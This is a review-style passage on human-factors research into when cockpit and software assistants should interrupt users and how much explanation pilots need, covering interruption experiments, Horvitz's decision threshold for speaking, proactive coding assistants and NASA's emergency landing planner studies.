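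## Experiments on interruption: when unrequested advice helps or annoys

Most advice from a cockpit assistant is less urgent than a stall warning, so its designers have some choice about when to deliver it. A person concentrating on one task still has to keep up with changing conditions, colleagues and automatic systems running in the background. Busy people with important jobs may therefore want their computers to interrupt them, though McFarlane and Latorella (2002) admit in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* that this seems absurd. To find out what harm interruptions do, researchers have deliberately interrupted pilots, students and programmers.

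### A patient aid and an impatient one

Automation etiquette is the degree to which a machine follows the social rules people expect of a colleague. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested whether it matters in technical work by varying only one part of it, the timing of text messages.

Sixteen people took part, some private or other non-airline pilots and some not pilots. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation in which one person does several flying-like tasks at once. Participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated aid helped them diagnose engine faults by telling them which readings to check. One message warned of a possible flame-out in engine 1 and suggested comparing the engine's pressure ratio with its exhaust temperature.

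The patient version of the aid gave five seconds' notice before a message. It stayed silent if the participant was already looking at the right reading, and waited until the participant had finished with one suggestion before giving the next. The impatient version gave no notice, told participants to do what they were already doing and pressed them to move on. Each version had a more reliable form, which was right about eight faults in ten, and a less reliable form, which was right about six.

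Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with the more reliable aid. They also did better with the patient aid than with the impatient one at both reliability levels. They did almost as well with the patient aid that was right 60% of the time as with the impatient aid that was right 80% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. "I hated it when it kept interrupting me," one participant said of the impatient version.

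Parasuraman and Miller conclude that good etiquette can compensate for low reliability, but their study had only 16 participants, and failing to find a difference between two conditions does not show that they are equal. The patient aid had better manners than the impatient one, but it also left out redundant messages, so participants had less to read while steering. Having less to read could by itself explain some of the improvement.

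Parasuraman and Miller ran four more people with vaguer interruptions, such as a reminder not to forget the engine readings, to test whether interruption alone had caused the harm in the main experiment. It made no significant difference whether these interruptions were intrusive. The researchers inferred that the harm came from nagging people about a task already in progress, not from interruption itself. But with four participants, the test could have detected only a very large effect, so ordinary distraction may still explain the harm.

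The trust ratings are more worrying than the diagnosis scores. At 60% reliability, the patient and impatient aids were wrong equally often, but people trusted the patient one more. Trust depended on how considerate the aid seemed as well as on how often it was right. The extra trust could be harmless, or even useful, if irritation had made people trust the impatient aid too little. The ratings don't show whether this happened, because they are not percentages and cannot be compared directly with a reliability of 60%.

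A better test would count how often participants followed the aid only on the four faults in ten that it got wrong. If they followed the patient aid into more of those mistakes, its good timing would have raised the average score but also increased overreliance. The overall share of correct diagnoses can't show whether this happened, because it combines the faults the aid got right with those it got wrong. Parasuraman and Miller reply to critics that the best results came from an aid that was both reliable and polite. That is a good reason to keep improving accuracy, but it doesn't address the risk that a pilot will trust a mediocre assistant because it is pleasant to work with.

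An assistant that holds back minor messages still has to announce its own failures. Parasuraman and Miller describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its GPS antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind and tide. A human navigator would have mentioned losing the signal. The ship's equipment displayed the loss so inconspicuously that the officers missed it, and they took the silence to mean that all was well. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

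### What an interruption does to a procedure

An interruption can cause errors after it ends. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) describes a Northwest Airlines crew preparing to leave Detroit in 1987 when a controller called with new taxi instructions and a warning about wind shear. After the call, the pilots did not return to their checklist, and they took off with the flaps in the wrong position. They mistook the resulting trouble for wind shear and crashed, and 156 people died. The interruption was not the only cause, since the alarm that should have caught the mistake had no electrical power. But the controller's message was correct, relevant and brief, as a good assistant's messages would be.

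In *Investigating Interruptions*, Latorella (1999) measured this kind of disruption at NASA's Langley Research Center. Fourteen airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator resembling a Boeing 737. During the descent they worked through set procedures, such as tuning radios and noting airport conditions. On some runs, air traffic control interrupted a procedure with an instruction the pilot had to carry out, such as a change of runway, speed or altitude.

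Interrupted pilots made 53% more errors in the procedure, which Latorella puts as one error in every two interrupted procedures, compared with one in every three uninterrupted ones. They took over seven seconds on average to acknowledge the instruction and another five to start on it, and they made about one error for every six instructions. Some errors were serious, such as entering the wrong runway. Yet the pilots finished the procedure and the instruction together about 1.6 seconds faster than the two would have taken separately, although that difference was only marginally significant. Latorella suggests that they may have hurried to make up for the interruption and lost accuracy as a result.

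Pilots were slower to start on an instruction that arrived in the middle of a step than on one that arrived between steps, but they made about as many procedural errors in both cases. When an instruction arrived between two steps, pilots made more errors if the steps were unrelated than if they were related, probably because finishing one of two related steps reminds the pilot of the other. An assistant that waits for any gap in a checklist may therefore interrupt when the pilot is especially likely to lose their place.

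*Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* (Latorella, 1998) compares spoken instructions with text instructions on a screen, for pilots who were listening to a recorded airport report and pilots who were reading a status page. Each figure is an average of 26 to 28 runs, depending on the measure.

| What the pilot was doing | How the instruction came | Seconds to acknowledge it | Further seconds before starting on it | Errors in the procedure | Errors in carrying out the instruction |
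|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Voice | 11.9 | 12.0 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Listening | Text | 14.7 | 23.7 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Reading | Voice | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Reading | Text | 9.9 | 11.0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Speaking to pilots while they were trying to listen to something else led to nearly one procedural error per run, more than twice as many as any other combination of message format and task. Text disrupted listening much less, but pilots took about 38 seconds to begin acting on it. That delay would be acceptable for a revised arrival time but not for an instruction to turn immediately. An assistant that talks should at least stay silent while the radio is in use, which equipment can easily detect.

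In this experiment, pilots made the fewest errors of both kinds when a text message interrupted a reading task, although psychologists have often argued that two tasks interfere less if one uses the eyes and the other the ears. Latorella explains that text stays on the screen, so the pilot can finish a thought and then come back to it. She proposes adding a playback button to give spoken messages the same advantage, and marking where the pilot left the interrupted task. An electronic checklist that highlights the next unfinished step already marks that place.

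Interruptions closer to the runway were more disruptive. Pilots acknowledged them later, took 1.3 seconds longer to start on them and made 51% more control inputs before returning to the procedure. Latorella lists several reasons not to apply her error rates directly to airlines. Each pilot flew alone, with no view outside, using unfamiliar procedures and dealing with far more events than usual. Some of the errors were only steps done in a different order, which would not matter on a real flight. She also accepted results at a significance level of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. However, the conditions resemble a difficult flight on which one pilot is ill and the controller keeps changing the plan.

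Pilots have to obey a controller's instructions, but they can ignore an assistant's advice. They still have to read or hear enough of the advice to know that it can wait.

### Four ways to time the same message

Designers can give users some say in when a message arrives. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested this on 36 people, most of them used to computers. They played a video game, moving stretcher-bearers to catch people who jumped from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times to be safe. Meanwhile, the computer set them puzzles in which they chose which of two coloured shapes matched a third by shape or by colour. A puzzle covered the game completely, but the game carried on underneath. Each round lasted four and a half minutes, with 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles.

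Everyone tried all four methods of delivering the puzzles. The last column of the table gives rough cockpit equivalents, which are not McFarlane's.

| Method | When a puzzle appeared | Main strength | Main weakness | Similar cockpit message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once, replacing the game | Players solved puzzles promptly | More wrong answers and mistaken key presses | A spoken "pull up" |
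| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a flash of 0.15 seconds | Players saved the most jumpers | Players put puzzles off, or never got to them | A light showing that a message is waiting |
| Mediated | When few jumpers were on the screen | Players completed about as many puzzles as with immediate delivery | Middling on most measures | A minor alert that the computer holds until after take-off |
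| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches between tasks | Players saved the fewest jumpers | A routine fuel check |

McFarlane recommends the negotiated method in general, and immediate interruption where small delays are critical. That matches the way aircraft designers already rank alerts.

The scheduled method did badly partly because puzzles piled up between releases. With 80 puzzles in 270 seconds, about seven would accumulate each time, and the player had to solve them all before seeing the game again. Grouping messages reduces the number of interruptions but makes each one longer. A pilot who receives seven minor suggestions at the end of a busy descent would have the same problem.

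The mediated method is closest to what many designers of cockpit assistants want, because the software estimates when the person is free. McFarlane's version did this by counting jumpers, a crude measure of how busy someone is. Its middling results are therefore weak evidence against assistants that use better measures, such as the workload sensors researchers have tried on pilots.

Seventeen people liked the negotiated method best, seven the mediated, six the immediate and five the scheduled, and one gave no usable answer. On several measures, people tended to perform better with the methods they ranked higher, which is an argument for letting users choose. Airlines have good reasons not to allow this, because two pilots who share a cockpit, and who may never have met before that day, need to know what the assistant will do.

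The puzzles in the game had nothing to do with the jumpers, whereas real advice bears on the task it interrupts. A pilot who puts off reading a message about the weather at the destination may be delaying news that would change the whole plan. Negotiation works best if the announcement indicates what the message is about. A pilot could judge the urgency from "Weather, Toulouse" but not from an unlabelled light.

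### Calculating when to speak

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned the choice between speaking and staying silent into a calculation. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates it with LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and offered to open the calendar if a message seemed to be about a meeting. LookOut used the words in the message to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help.

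There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or does not, and the program either offers it or stays silent. Each outcome has a utility *u*, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utilities are

speaking: *p* × *u*(speak, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(speak, unwanted)

silence: *p* × *u*(silent, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(silent, unwanted)

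The program should speak if the first total is higher. Let *B* be the benefit of wanted help, which is *u*(speak, wanted) minus *u*(silent, wanted). Let *C* be the cost of a needless interruption, which is *u*(silent, unwanted) minus *u*(speak, unwanted). Speaking is then better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

Suppose an assistant has found a diversion airport with slightly better weather. Using invented numbers, say the suggestion has a benefit of 10 if the pilot wants it, and a needless message in the cruise has a harm of 1. The assistant should then make the suggestion if the probability that the pilot wants it is above 1/11, or 0.09. On final approach, the same message could distract the pilot from the runway, so say the harm is 20, which raises the threshold to 20/30, or 0.67. An assistant that estimates the probability at 0.5 should make the suggestion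 in the cruise but not on final approach.

The content of the message matters as much as the phase of flight. If the crew may have forgotten the landing gear, the benefit of speaking might be 1,000. Even if the harm from interrupting is 20, the threshold for speaking then falls to about 0.02, so complete silence on final approach would be as poor a policy as constant talk. The same reasoning justifies a terrain alarm that is usually false, as long as the benefit of a true alert is large enough.

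Horvitz also allows the program to ask before acting. A question usually does less harm than unwanted help, but it is less useful than immediate help to someone who needs it. On final approach, suppose a question has a value of 7 if the pilot wants the advice and −5 if not, while the full advice still has a value of 10 or −20. Silence is then best when the probability that the pilot wants the advice is below 0.42, the question is best between 0.42 and 0.83, and the full advice is best above that. In a cockpit, the "question" could be a small marker showing that a better airport is available. The marker would still be unrequested, but the pilot could dismiss it with a glance.

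A system can also wait before offering help. Horvitz's team found that people wanted more time to read long emails before LookOut offered help, so the program waited longer when the message was longer. It learned how long to wait, and how likely a user was to want the calendar, from users' behavior. The version Horvitz describes was initially trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar.

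A cockpit assistant would have much less data to learn from. A pilot may go years without a real diversion, and simulator sessions can supply only some of the missing examples. The assistant may also be unable to detect what the pilot already knows. Parasuraman and Miller's patient aid could detect which engine readings a participant had opened, but a pilot who has noticed a thunderstorm and is thinking about it may not touch anything. The assistant also has to estimate the probability that a message would be useful, rather than wanted, because a crew that has forgotten the landing gear does not want help with it. Usefulness is harder to learn from pilots' reactions.

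The advice may also be wrong. Suppose that it is right with probability *r*, and that when a pilot who wants help follows it, right advice has a benefit of 10 and wrong advice does harm of 30. The average benefit, *B*, is then 10*r* − 30(1 − *r*). At 80% reliability *B* is 2, and with *C* at its cruise value of 1 the threshold for speaking rises from 0.09 to 0.33. At 60% *B* is −6, and the assistant should never speak, because good timing lowers *C* but cannot make *B* positive. The conclusion that good manners can offset poor reliability therefore fails, at least for decisions in which an error does great harm. An explanation that is easy to check can make a message worth sending, because it reduces the harm by helping the pilot catch some of the bad advice.

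The calculation also treats each message separately. On Qantas flight 32, many of the messages could have passed such a test individually, and the crew still spent 50 minutes working through them. The calculation should treat an interruption as more harmful when more messages are already waiting. It should also include the effect on later messages, since a pilot who has dismissed five useless suggestions will probably give the sixth less attention.

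Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip introduced with Office 97, is the best-known example of software that offered help without making this calculation. If a user began a document with "Dear", it offered help with writing a letter, even to people who had written hundreds. Horvitz's group had built a prototype called Lumiere, which estimated from users' actions whether they needed help. The released product used simpler rules to decide when the Assistant appeared, and it kept no lasting record of what each user could already do. The probability that an experienced typist wanted the tips was close to zero, and declining them did little to reduce the offers. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

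LookOut could also use an animated character, so the paper clip's cartoon face was probably not the main problem. If the user did not answer, LookOut's character made an apologetic gesture and vanished, and it waited less time when the program estimated that the user was unlikely to want help. Research software had faults similar to the paper clip's. Miller, who had begun arguing for human-computer etiquette in 2000, complained that many adaptive systems "behaved like little children", interrupting people to show off and continuing after they had stopped being useful.

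### Programmers and assistants that speak first

Language models, the AI behind chatbots, can now give advice on almost anything, so many more interruptions are possible than in 1997. Recent experiments have mostly studied programmers, who are easy to observe because the computer records everything they type. Only some of the results apply to pilots.

*Assistance or Disruption* (2025) tested three versions of an AI assistant with 18 computer science students working on three small programming projects. The first version answered only when the student asked. The second offered help unprompted. The third did too, but it also displayed its own cursor and a short note such as "Writing code..." so that students could see what it was doing. All three used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

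The two unprompted versions intervened 398 times. Students used the help in 53% of cases, ignored or overlooked it in 35%, and in the remaining 12% tried it, found it useless and had to undo or dismiss it. They accepted help most often just after completing a definite action. They took up 73% of the offers that followed a change of several lines, such as pasting in a block of code, and 67% of those that followed running the program. When the assistant sent a message after every finished block of code, students ignored about half its messages, many of which only acknowledged the work and offered more help.

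Pauses were a poor signal for offering help. Students said that when they did nothing for 30 seconds they were usually thinking hard, and that they would rather ask for help themselves once they had failed to find an answer. The researchers had assumed that such a pause meant a student was stuck or had attention to spare. Comments in the code were also an ambiguous signal. Students accepted 69% of the offers that followed a comment, but some had only been writing notes to themselves and found the response intrusive.

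On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited to be asked, 4.6 for the plain unprompted version and 3.8 for the unprompted version with a visible cursor. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the cursor may not have helped. Unprompted help did not make the students significantly faster, but they spent less time interpreting each response, about 19 seconds compared with 35. Half of them shifted towards watching and reviewing while the assistant wrote the code, and one noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". For a pilot, the equivalent would be a loss of situation awareness.

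*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers through five days of normal work. An assistant built into a JetBrains code editor made 229 offers to improve the quality of their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the offers made after a commit, when a programmer records a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made mid-task, for instance after they had rejected an edit by the AI. One programmer in an earlier trial explained, "I separate writing code and optimizing it."

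The programmers took 45 seconds on average to interpret an unprompted suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for a response they had requested. Kuo and colleagues read this as a sign that well-timed suggestions fit people's thinking better. It could equally mean that people ask for help with harder problems.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), one of several recent works to stress timing, concludes from earlier studies that "timing matters as much as content". The two programming experiments cannot establish that, because the content changed along with the timing. The assistant offered a review of finished work after a commit, but after a rejected edit it offered more of the kind of help the programmer had just turned down, which might have been unwelcome at any time. A fair test would deliver the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments.

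The finding about pauses probably carries over to pilots. A pilot who is not touching the controls may be bored in the cruise or working out whether the fuel will last, and an assistant that monitors only the controls cannot tell which. A completed action is a better cue, because the assistant can detect it and the pilot may want to know the result. Levelling off at a new altitude or completing a checklist might be such a cue, as running a program is in programming.

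A break between tasks is not always a good time to interrupt a pilot. A programmer who has just made a commit has saved the work and will return to the same screen, whereas a pilot between two unrelated checklist items has to remember what comes next while the aircraft keeps moving. Pilots in Latorella's study made more errors after being interrupted at that point. It is therefore safer to interrupt at the end of a whole procedure than between two steps.

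Programmers can also safely ignore half of an assistant's suggestions, or leave them until later. Forty-five seconds is a short time for a programmer to spend on a suggestion about tidier code, but it is almost a fifth of the time available to the pilot of a light aircraft with four minutes of gliding left.

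## How much explanation pilots need: NASA's landing planners and later tests

A shorter explanation takes less time to read, but the pilot may lose that time looking up what it left out. In two experiments relevant to this trade-off, researchers gave airline pilots landing advice from NASA software with three different amounts of explanation, then studied what the pilots trusted, checked and chose.

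### One diversion, three amounts of explanation

NASA designed its Emergency Landing Planner to help the crew of a damaged airliner choose a runway. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes how the software uses the aircraft's position and condition, along with data on weather, terrain and runways, to search for routes the aircraft can still fly. If damage rules out steep turns, it plans gentler ones. It estimates the risks of the route, the approach and the landing, combines them into a single score and ranks the runways.

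Pilots had already tried the planner in an earlier NASA simulator experiment. In very poor weather, it generally led to quicker and better decisions. But many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and wind, and those who chose a worse option with a longer runway tended to crash in the simulator. Ho and colleagues thought pilots might choose differently if they could see how risky each option was.

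Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill on a flight from Denver to San Francisco, and the crew cannot return to Denver. One option is to divert to Cheyenne, Wyoming. The medical emergency is one of the experiment's scenarios, but the details for Cheyenne below combine several examples from the study into one invented case.

| Amount of explanation | What the pilot saw about Cheyenne |
|---|---|
| None | The weather report, the type of approach, the runway's number and length, its distance and bearing, ratings of the airport's medical and other facilities, and a map of the route |
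| Percentage only | The same, plus a 34% chance of completing the approach and landing, marked in red |
| Percentage with reasons | The same, plus a rating for each stage: route "good", approach "excellent", runway "unacceptable" because the crosswind is too high |

The 34% is the chance of landing on the first attempt. The remaining 66% is not the chance of a crash, because a pilot whose aircraft is sound can climb away and try again or go elsewhere. The researchers explained this to the pilots in training, but a crew that first saw the number in an emergency could easily misread it.

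The planner has no information about the sick passenger and does not use the ratings of medical facilities, so the pilot has to weigh a risky runway near a good hospital against a safer runway farther from one.

### Twelve pilots and a set of slides

Ho and colleagues recruited 12 airline pilots, ten of them captains, all with more than 5,000 hours of airline flying. Each pilot worked through six scenarios around Denver, two at each level of explanation. In this low-fidelity test, the pilots clicked through PowerPoint slides and said aloud what they were thinking, with no aircraft to fly and no time limit.

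For each scenario, the slides listed five runways in random order so that pilots could not just copy the planner's ranking. The pilots rated the safety of each runway, then ranked all five based on everything they knew. In three scenarios, the pilot and the planner had the same relevant facts. In the other three, the pilot also had information that the planner lacked, such as the passenger's illness.

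After each pair of scenarios the pilots rated seven statements about trust, for instance that they would feel comfortable relying on the planner in future. Trust rose with the amount of explanation. The statistical test gave *F*(2, 22) = 4.92, with *p* below 0.05. Those figures are enough to calculate partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size:

(4.92 × 2) / (4.92 × 2 + 22) ≈ 0.31.

The amount of explanation accounted for about 31% of the variation in each pilot's trust from one condition to another. That is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from 12 people. Among the pairwise comparisons, only the difference between no explanation and the percentage with reasons was statistically significant.

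All 12 pilots preferred to have the reasons. One said, "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". Trust rose even though the same software, no more reliable than before, produced the advice in every condition. As with the patient aid in Parasuraman and Miller's experiment, the ratings alone cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

The pilots also rated their workload on a ten-point scale, and the averages for the three conditions were within about a point of each other. The differences were not statistically significant. Workload was lowest with the percentage alone, and Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots may have relied on that number and put less effort into studying anything else. Partial eta squared for workload works out at 0.13, so there may be a real effect that 12 pilots were too few to detect. The pilots also had no time limit and no aircraft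 to control, so little else demanded their attention while they read.

### Six aircraft to land at once

The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner uses the same basic calculation at a ground station. NASA was studying how airliners might fly with smaller crews, and one idea was a "super dispatcher" who would help several flights from the ground. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flight hours, to play this role.

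The pilots worked under time pressure in a realistic simulated ground station. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find runways for six aircraft. The planner's best option had an 80–100% chance of a successful landing at the first attempt for three of the aircraft, and a 40–65% chance for the other three. Each pilot therefore made 36 diversion decisions, and the group made 432.

The planner now recommended a runway and, as before, gave no explanation, a percentage, or a percentage with reasons. In all three cases, pilots could look up the data behind the recommendation. Computer logs recorded whether they did so, whether they looked at other airports, and whether they accepted the recommendation.

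| What the pilots did | Low-risk aircraft, no explanation | Low-risk aircraft, either explanation | High-risk aircraft, no explanation | High-risk aircraft, either explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather report or approach chart for the recommended runway | about 62% | 28–34% | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports | 74% | 37–38% | 73% | 76–78% |
| Accepted the recommendation | 79% | up to 95% | 79% | 73–86% |

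Trust again rose with the amount of explanation, *F*(2, 22) = 4.39, which gives a partial eta squared of about 0.29. Pilots checked less when they had an explanation (*p* = 0.015), even if it was only a percentage, and adding reasons made no significant difference.

Sadler and colleagues' own tests do not support two other claims in their abstract, that pilots checked more when risk was high and that they agreed more when explanations were fuller. Pilots checked 49% of the high-risk recommendations and 43% of the low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The amount of explanation had no significant effect on agreement, but pilots did accept significantly fewer of the high-risk recommendations (*p* = 0.046).

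The ground station was more realistic than the slides, but it still differed from a cockpit in that the pilots did not have to fly and made each decision without talking to a crew or a controller. Their time pressure came from handling several aircraft, whereas a crew with a failed engine has one aircraft and far more at stake.

### Fewer checks: time saved or errors missed?

The pilots may have checked less because some of their checking had been wasted effort. Without a percentage, they looked at other airports for about three-quarters of the aircraft, whether the risk was high or low. They could have worked out which aircraft were in trouble from the weather reports and charts, but nothing in their behaviour suggests that they did. With a percentage, they looked at other airports half as often for low-risk aircraft and kept looking for high-risk ones, which is a sensible use of time for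 someone with six aircraft to land.

Six of the 12 pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they had only the percentage, and two did when they also had the reasons. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that reasons help pilots decide when to reject a recommendation.

More worryingly, the explanations may have discouraged checks the pilots should have made. Pilots checked the weather and charts about a third less, even for the high-risk aircraft. The drop was as large with the percentage alone, which gives a pilot nothing to test, as with the reasons.

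Sadler and colleagues' study cannot settle the question because they planted no errors. The planner always recommended the option it had calculated to be best, so pilots risked little by skipping a check. The logs therefore contain no evidence of what happens when a pilot skips a check and the planner is wrong.

The scenarios on slides come closer, because in half of them the planner lacked an important fact. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The pooled ranking is the average order chosen by the 12 pilots.

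| Comparison | No explanation | Percentage only | Percentage with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and planner, when both had the same facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilots and planner, when the pilots knew more | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pilots and their pooled ranking, when the pilots knew more | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.78 may not reflect trust, because pilots could have produced it just by sorting the runways by their percentages. They evidently didn't do this when they knew more than the planner, since the percentages had no such effect there. But when they were given the reasons, their rankings moved towards the planner's and away from those of their colleagues. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that the reasons were too convincing and led pilots to agree when they should have disagreed.

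That would be overreliance. This result is the best evidence in either experiment for the worrying interpretation, but it is weak because the change was not statistically significant, each figure rests on roughly a dozen rankings, and the scenarios differed. The pooled ranking also shows only what most of the pilots preferred, not a correct answer. Some may have cared more about the hospital and others about the runway.

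The total number of checks is not enough to tell which reading is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and that a check always exposes an error. Pilots in the ground-station experiment checked about 63% of recommendations without an explanation and about 37% with one. If they spread their checks evenly over right and wrong advice, they would make 630 checks and miss about 18 errors without explanations, but make 370 checks and miss about 31 errors with them. Explanations would then lead to 260 fewer checks and 13 more missed errors. But if the explanations made the bad advice stand out, pilots could use 50 of their 370 checks on the 50 errors and miss none.

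An experiment that separates these possibilities has to include some wrong recommendations whose errors a pilot could discover. For example, the planner might use a weather report from before snow began to fall. Independent experts would decide in advance which runway was best. If explanations eliminate only needless checks, pilots will check less when the planner is right but just as often when it is wrong, and will reject as much bad advice as before. If explanations discourage needed checks, pilots will check less in both cases and accept more bad advice. The experimenters should also track pilots' eye movements, because a pilot who reads the reasons carefully may be checking the advice without opening another window.

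Each pilot should be given only one such error, near the end of the session, because pilots who saw repeated errors would quickly learn to distrust the planner. The experiment therefore needs many pilots. If the share who catch the error fell from 63% to 37%, researchers would need about 57 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing three amounts of explanation would take about 170 pilots, fourteen times as many as in either NASA experiment.

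Designers can meanwhile make recommendations easier to check. The pilots at the ground station complained about how many menus they had to open to find the weather and the charts, and many wanted both to appear automatically beside the recommendation. They may have skipped some checks more because of the menus than because they trusted the planner. If the crosswind appeared next to the planner's choice, a pilot could check that choice at a glance.

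### Which question the explanation answers

In these experiments, "more explanation" meant adding different kinds of information. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) sorts explanations by the question they answer, into three levels that correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. The example below shows how the levels might look for the sick passenger, with Colorado Springs as the planner's first choice. Its details are invented.

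| Level | Question about the planner | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What did it decide, and from what information? | "Colorado Springs, runway 35L. Weather report 20 minutes old. Medical facilities not considered." |
| 2. Comprehension | Why did it decide that? | "Cheyenne has an easier approach, but the crosswind on its runway is too high." |
| 3. Projection | What will it do next, or what would change its decision? | "If the crosswind at Cheyenne drops below 25 knots, Cheyenne becomes first choice." |

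A higher level of explanation is not necessarily longer or more detailed. For this crew, the most valuable words in the table are probably "medical facilities not considered", which belong to the lowest level. The pilots in the slide experiment learned in training about this omission shortly before they needed to know it, while a real crew might have heard about it a year earlier.

In these terms, NASA's researchers added level 3 information before level 2. Sadler and colleagues class the percentage as projection (level 3), because it predicts how the landing will go, and the reasons as comprehension (level 2). They also cite an argument that in an emergency a pilot may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, because reading the reasons could delay the decision too long. Their finding that reasons made no difference to checking is consistent with that argument, but doesn't show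 that leaving the reasons out would be safe.

At the second level, Sanneman and Shah draw on the idea that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. A pilot wants to know why the planner chose Colorado Springs instead of Cheyenne, and a list of Colorado Springs' merits doesn't quite answer that. This may explain why the pilots at the ground station kept searching when the risk was high. They seemed to believe the planner's estimate for the recommended runway, but not that it had found the best one. One pilot suggested an improvement to how the planner decides that was practically the method it already used. A sentence comparing the first choice with the runner-up might have reduced the searching. It still would not show pilots how the information fits what they already intend to do, a question pilots have raised about other assistants.

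The third level includes working backwards from a desired result ("what would have to change for Cheyenne to be acceptable?") and forwards from a possible change ("what if the cloud at Colorado Springs gets lower?"). Both would help a crew half an hour from landing, because the weather may change on the way, but they would be of little use to a pilot gliding towards the only field within reach.

Sanneman and Shah recommend goal-directed task analysis for deciding what a particular user needs. The designer lists the user's goals, breaks them into smaller goals, identifies the decisions each one requires, and works out what information each decision needs at each level. Ho and colleagues had done something similar with experienced pilots before their experiment. Their analysis starts with the state of the aircraft and how well it can still fly, then covers finding runways, judging their quality,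 examining the routes and making a choice. It also lists the availability of emergency facilities, "if needed". The planner had no data on the passengers, so it could not determine when those facilities were needed.

Sanneman and Shah would then test an explanation by freezing the simulator and asking questions, as in tests of situation awareness, but about the system's behaviour. In the medical diversion, the experimenter could ask which runway the planner ranks first, why it rejected Cheyenne, what it has left out and what would change its recommendation. The answers would also help to interpret the skipped checks. Pilots who didn't open the weather report have probably saved time if they know about the crosswind, but are less prepared than before if they know only the percentage.

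The framework helps a designer choose what an explanation contains. How much of it to show at once, and how often, depends on workload, which Sanneman and Shah treat separately. Their main example is an imaginary planetary rover looking for water, so the case for using the framework in a cockpit is based more on argument than on measurements of pilots.

### Newer tests with pilots, spacecraft and controllers

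The German aerospace centre DLR has asked more directly how much an assistant should explain to pilots. In September and October 2025, 21 commercial pilots took part in a cockpit simulator study of AIR-DA, an assistant developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing (DLR, 2025). During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA follows the pilot's conversation with air traffic control and helps with instructions and clearances. During cruise, it supports situation awareness and decisions, and later it helps the pilot prepare for arrival and landing.

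The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions and assessed workload and situation awareness. Eye tracking could show whether a pilot compares AIR-DA's version of a clearance with another source, while a questionnaire would rely on the pilot's own account. The researchers were still evaluating the data when DLR described the study on 20 November 2025. CORDIS also refers to results still to come, and none appear to have been published since.

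Comparing flights with and without AIR-DA can show whether the assistant reduces workload, but not how much it should explain. Testing that would require giving some pilots more information about the AI than others, as in the NASA experiments. Each pilot also went through the same three situations twice, so the researchers need to separate the effect of AIR-DA from the advantage of having seen the problem before.

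Spaceflight researchers have compared kinds of explanation more systematically. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, *Human Factors*, 2026) used a simulator in which conditions keep changing, and measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference together. Using several measures matters because an explanation can succeed on one and fail on another. For example, all 12 of the pilots who used NASA's slides preferred the fullest explanation, but that experiment had no independent measure of whether they chose better runways with it.

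In another spaceflight experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with the help of an AI agent, under varying levels of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Participants did worse when uncertainty was high, which was also when the more advanced explanations improved their performance most. A landing planner might therefore give one line when a single runway is clearly best and a fuller comparison when two are close. This works only if the planner estimates its uncertainty accurately. If its weather report is outdated, it may calculate a high confidence level and keep its explanation short.

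The most detailed recent evidence on workload comes from air traffic controllers. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training at a French aviation school. The participants worked in a realistic simulator with software that finds ways to keep aircraft apart. The software generates many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best and recombines them.

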